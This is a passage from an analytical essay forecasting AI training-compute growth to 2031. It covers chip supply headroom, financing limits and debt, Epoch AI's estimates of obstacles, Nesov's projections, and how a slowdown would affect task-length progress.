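| Possible growth from all three | – | 6× | 71× |
| Time covered, if the gap is 2× a year | – | 2.6 years | 6.2 years |

Counting from the start of 2026, the headroom runs out in either the second half of 2028 or early 2032. The later date assumes that one company spends a year using a third of the world's AI chips on one model, which is hard to imagine while demand for tokens exceeds supply. Astra was also a factor of four below the 5×-a-year trend that starts from GPT-4, and returning to that trend would immediately use up two years of headroom. Growth of 5× a year is more likely to end near the earlier date, while growth of 3.4× a year could last several years longer.

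### Whether spending can speed up the supply

Once frontier developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow 4× a year only if chip sales do. You takes price-performance to improve about 30% a year, so spending has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about threefold, every year. He expected companies to spend perhaps $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. Tripling from there gives:

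- 2028: $3.1 trillion
- 2029: $9.5 trillion
- 2030: $29 trillion

The last figure is nearly a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. World output would have to grow nearly 70% a year from 2027 to 2030 for that figure to be only 5% of the total. Even if price-performance improved 49% a year, as it did for buyers during the switch to Blackwell, spending would need to grow 2.7× a year. You concludes that compute scaling is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

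Forecasts for 2027 are far below that pace. The last column multiplies spending growth by 1.3 for better price-performance.

| Forecast for 2027 | Spending | Growth in spending | Implied growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, all AI-related spending | $1.4 trillion | nearly 2× | about 2.5× |
| Goldman Sachs, largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| Moody's, five cloud companies and CoreWeave | over $1 trillion | about 1.25× | 1.6× |
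| Entext, a London research firm | – | about 1.25× | 1.6× |

The Moody's figures come from Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), and the rest come from Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028. Its $7 trillion total for 2027 to 2031 averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027.

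If spending on chips levelled off, growth in the world's computing power would slow gradually. Chips bought in the past year make up about 60% of that computing power. If spending stays flat and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, the total grows 1.8× in the first year, 1.6× in the second and 1.5× in the third. That is why You sees no reason to expect a sudden "wall".

Such forecasts have often been too low, because spending has kept pace with its trend or exceeded it. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would make $155.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter, and they made $156.1 billion (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In the third quarter Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before, according to calculations from their reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald,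 2026). Their combined plans for the year came down slightly in October, to $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft had cut its figure, by $5 billion, and it blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity, so the shortage was of chips and buildings rather than money.

However, the companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own operations. Fitting trends from 2023 to early 2026, Epoch AI found that the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 23% a year and their capital spending 70%, so spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In their latest quarter, the five spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending. Alphabet and Meta fell short sooner than Epoch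 AI's trends had projected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the second half of that year for Meta.

Further growth therefore depends on lenders and shareholders. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and securities in October, but its shares fell 7% after it reported negative free cash flow and raised the low end of its spending plans. In a Bank of America survey (cited by PYMNTS), 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of high-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and thinks debt markets are near their limit at that scale. Moody's believes most of the large cloud companies can take on more debt, but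 warns that borrowing costs could eventually hold back spending.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from how Anthropic funded its data centers. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all the money. About $34.5 billion went to a company set up to buy Google TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and $15.2 billion went to the builders of five data centers. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on the chips. Google backs the rent on the buildings.

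The deal is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow many times its yearly revenue. It is weaker evidence that developers can borrow the amounts needed later, because Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the money for the chips. Lenders without the guarantee asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, although they are also repaid after the other lenders. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would require around $700 billion of debt, about 1.5 times JPMorgan's forecast for all high-grade AI bonds in 2027.

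More money would not immediately bring more chips either. Moody's reports that buyers have booked almost all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028, and that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Epoch AI guesses in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build and having the chips. It extrapolates that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year, would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. Epoch AI adds that training runs could still grow 5× a year for a while by using a larger share of the stock, so its conclusion does not conflict with the headroom calculation.

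### The case that scaling continues

The most thorough argument against an early slowdown is Epoch AI's 2024 study of what might stop training compute from growing 4× a year until 2030. It found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. For each possible obstacle it estimated the largest run that the obstacle would allow:

| Obstacle | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
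|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data through ever larger models | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the constraint most likely to limit training compute first, followed by chips. The study covered what was physically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for it.

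JPMorgan's plateau would still allow a run of that size. Using 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 8.6 months, at a third of peak 8-bit speed, would take about 14 million H100-equivalents, or about 7 GW of Rubins. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5× in 2026, as sales have recently, and then follows JPMorgan's path, it would reach about 360 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would need 4% of them, compared with 1.6% for Astra. A developer that owned a fifth of the world's chips would need a fifth of its fleet for the run. The supply is sufficient because reaching that size from Astra takes growth of only about 3.4× a year, and part of that growth comes from training for longer.

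No single site is likely to hold 14 million H100-equivalents for some time. The largest sites due around the end of 2027 will have 3.5 to 3.7 million each, so the developer would have to link about four of them. Developers already train models on more than one cluster, and Epoch AI names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. Its 2024 study found that links between sites in line with current trends would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Linking sites lets a training run use more chips than one building can hold, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips.

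Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph reached a less favourable estimate in a paper discussed in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. They calculated that, on the hardware of the time, no run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could finish efficiently within three months, because moving data between chips would take longer than the arithmetic. Longer runs raise that ceiling, as do faster links and memory, both of which Nvidia has since improved considerably. The estimate is still a reason to doubt that developers could make up for short runs simply by adding more chips.

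Earlier predictions of a slowdown have a mixed record. The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* argued that using ten times GPT-5's training compute would require a data center of 1 to 2.5 GW, which did not yet exist and would take years to build. Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed 1 GW by 2026, and Astra needed only about 0.3 GW because a Blackwell GPU does far more arithmetic per watt than older chips. The post was wrong that data center power would be the obstacle, but growth since GPT-4 has been slower than 5× a year.

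Economic growth from AI itself is the boldest part of the case. OpenAI tripled its annualized revenue in the year to August 2026, while very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in sales have ever doubled them in a year, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% was a slowdown for the company, but four such quarters would still mean 4.7-fold growth. If the two companies' combined revenue of $105 billion tripled twice more, it would reach $945 billion in August 2028, about what the industry was spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. That could pay for several more years of rising investment, but not for spending that triples every year until 2030, unless AI had by then also made the rest of the economy grow at unprecedented rates.

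### Forecasts of training compute to 2031

Nesov based his forecasts on how much power one AI company might have and what share of it would go to pretraining. He assumed training runs that last three months and reach 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. The last column extends his 2026 figure by assuming growth of 5× a year.

| Year | Pretraining run (FLOP) | Growth over the year before | Power used | At 5× a year |
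|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× | 1 GW | 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× | 3 GW | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0× | 5 GW | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3× | 7 GW | 8.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× | 11 GW | 4.1 × 10³⁰ |

Growth averages 3.9× a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2× a year from 2028 to 2031. It varies from year to year because he assigns whole chip generations to either training or serving customers. By 2031 his projected run is one-eighteenth the size that the 5× trend would give. Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and his projection reaches that size about a year later.

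The slower growth after 2028 comes mainly from his estimate of each company's total power, which rises from 10 GW at the end of 2027 to 17, 28 and 40 GW in the following years. By 2028, the share of that power used by a training run has already jumped to about a third. The forecast holds run length fixed at three months. A run of 8.6 months on the same chips would reach about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, which would raise growth after 2028 to 3.1× a year.

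Nesov also expects data to run short. He assumes 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, while a model trained with 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would ideally train on 3,000 trillion. The developer would have to repeat the data about four times and make the model larger than it otherwise would, so each FLOP would improve the model less. Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030, and the low end of that range is twice Nesov's figure.

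### What a slowdown would mean for capabilities

Forecasters often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes such measurements. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared them with estimates of training compute. The original fit gave five times the task length for ten times the compute. A fit to OpenAI's GPT models alone gave 3.2 times the task length and matched its data more closely, but it used only four data points.

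These fits give a rough estimate of how a slowdown in compute growth would affect task length. If tenfold compute gives fivefold task length, task length doubles every 7.4 months when compute grows 5× a year, and every 13 months when it grows 2.5× a year. Over five years, task length would rise 280-fold at the faster rate and 25-fold at the slower one. The GPT-only fit gives doubling times of 10 and 18 months for the same two rates.

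This overstates the damage, because models improved for other reasons while their compute grew, and a simple fit credits all of it to compute. Better algorithms were the main other reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of their pace:

- Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, equivalent to 2.8× a year.
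- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025.
- Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3× a year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, Epoch AI's figure reflects the cost of training one, and Amodei was guessing.

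Effective compute is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year while training compute grows 5×, and 7.5× a year once training compute slows to 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is 26% slower, compared with 43% slower if compute were the only source of progress. With the 26% slowdown, the doubling time for task length in the first fit would go from 7.4 months to about 10, and task length would rise about 65-fold in five years. Reinforcement learning complicates all these figures because it has become a large part of training compute, and the compute totals used in the fits may leave much of it out.

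Nesov's comparison of future models implies a larger effect. He expects the best model of 2028 to surpass that of 2026 by about as much as Claude Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized 2025 model. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large and take three years instead of two, so yearly progress would be less than half as fast. His forecast takes into account the shortage of data as well as slower growth in compute, and he warns that an advance in algorithms could overturn it at any time.

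Algorithmic progress may depend on the chip supply. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, which already use more of their research compute than the final runs do. If the chips available for experiments also grew more slowly, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the loss would return to the full 43%. AI agents that do research could counteract this slowdown by choosing better experiments, but they run on the same chips.
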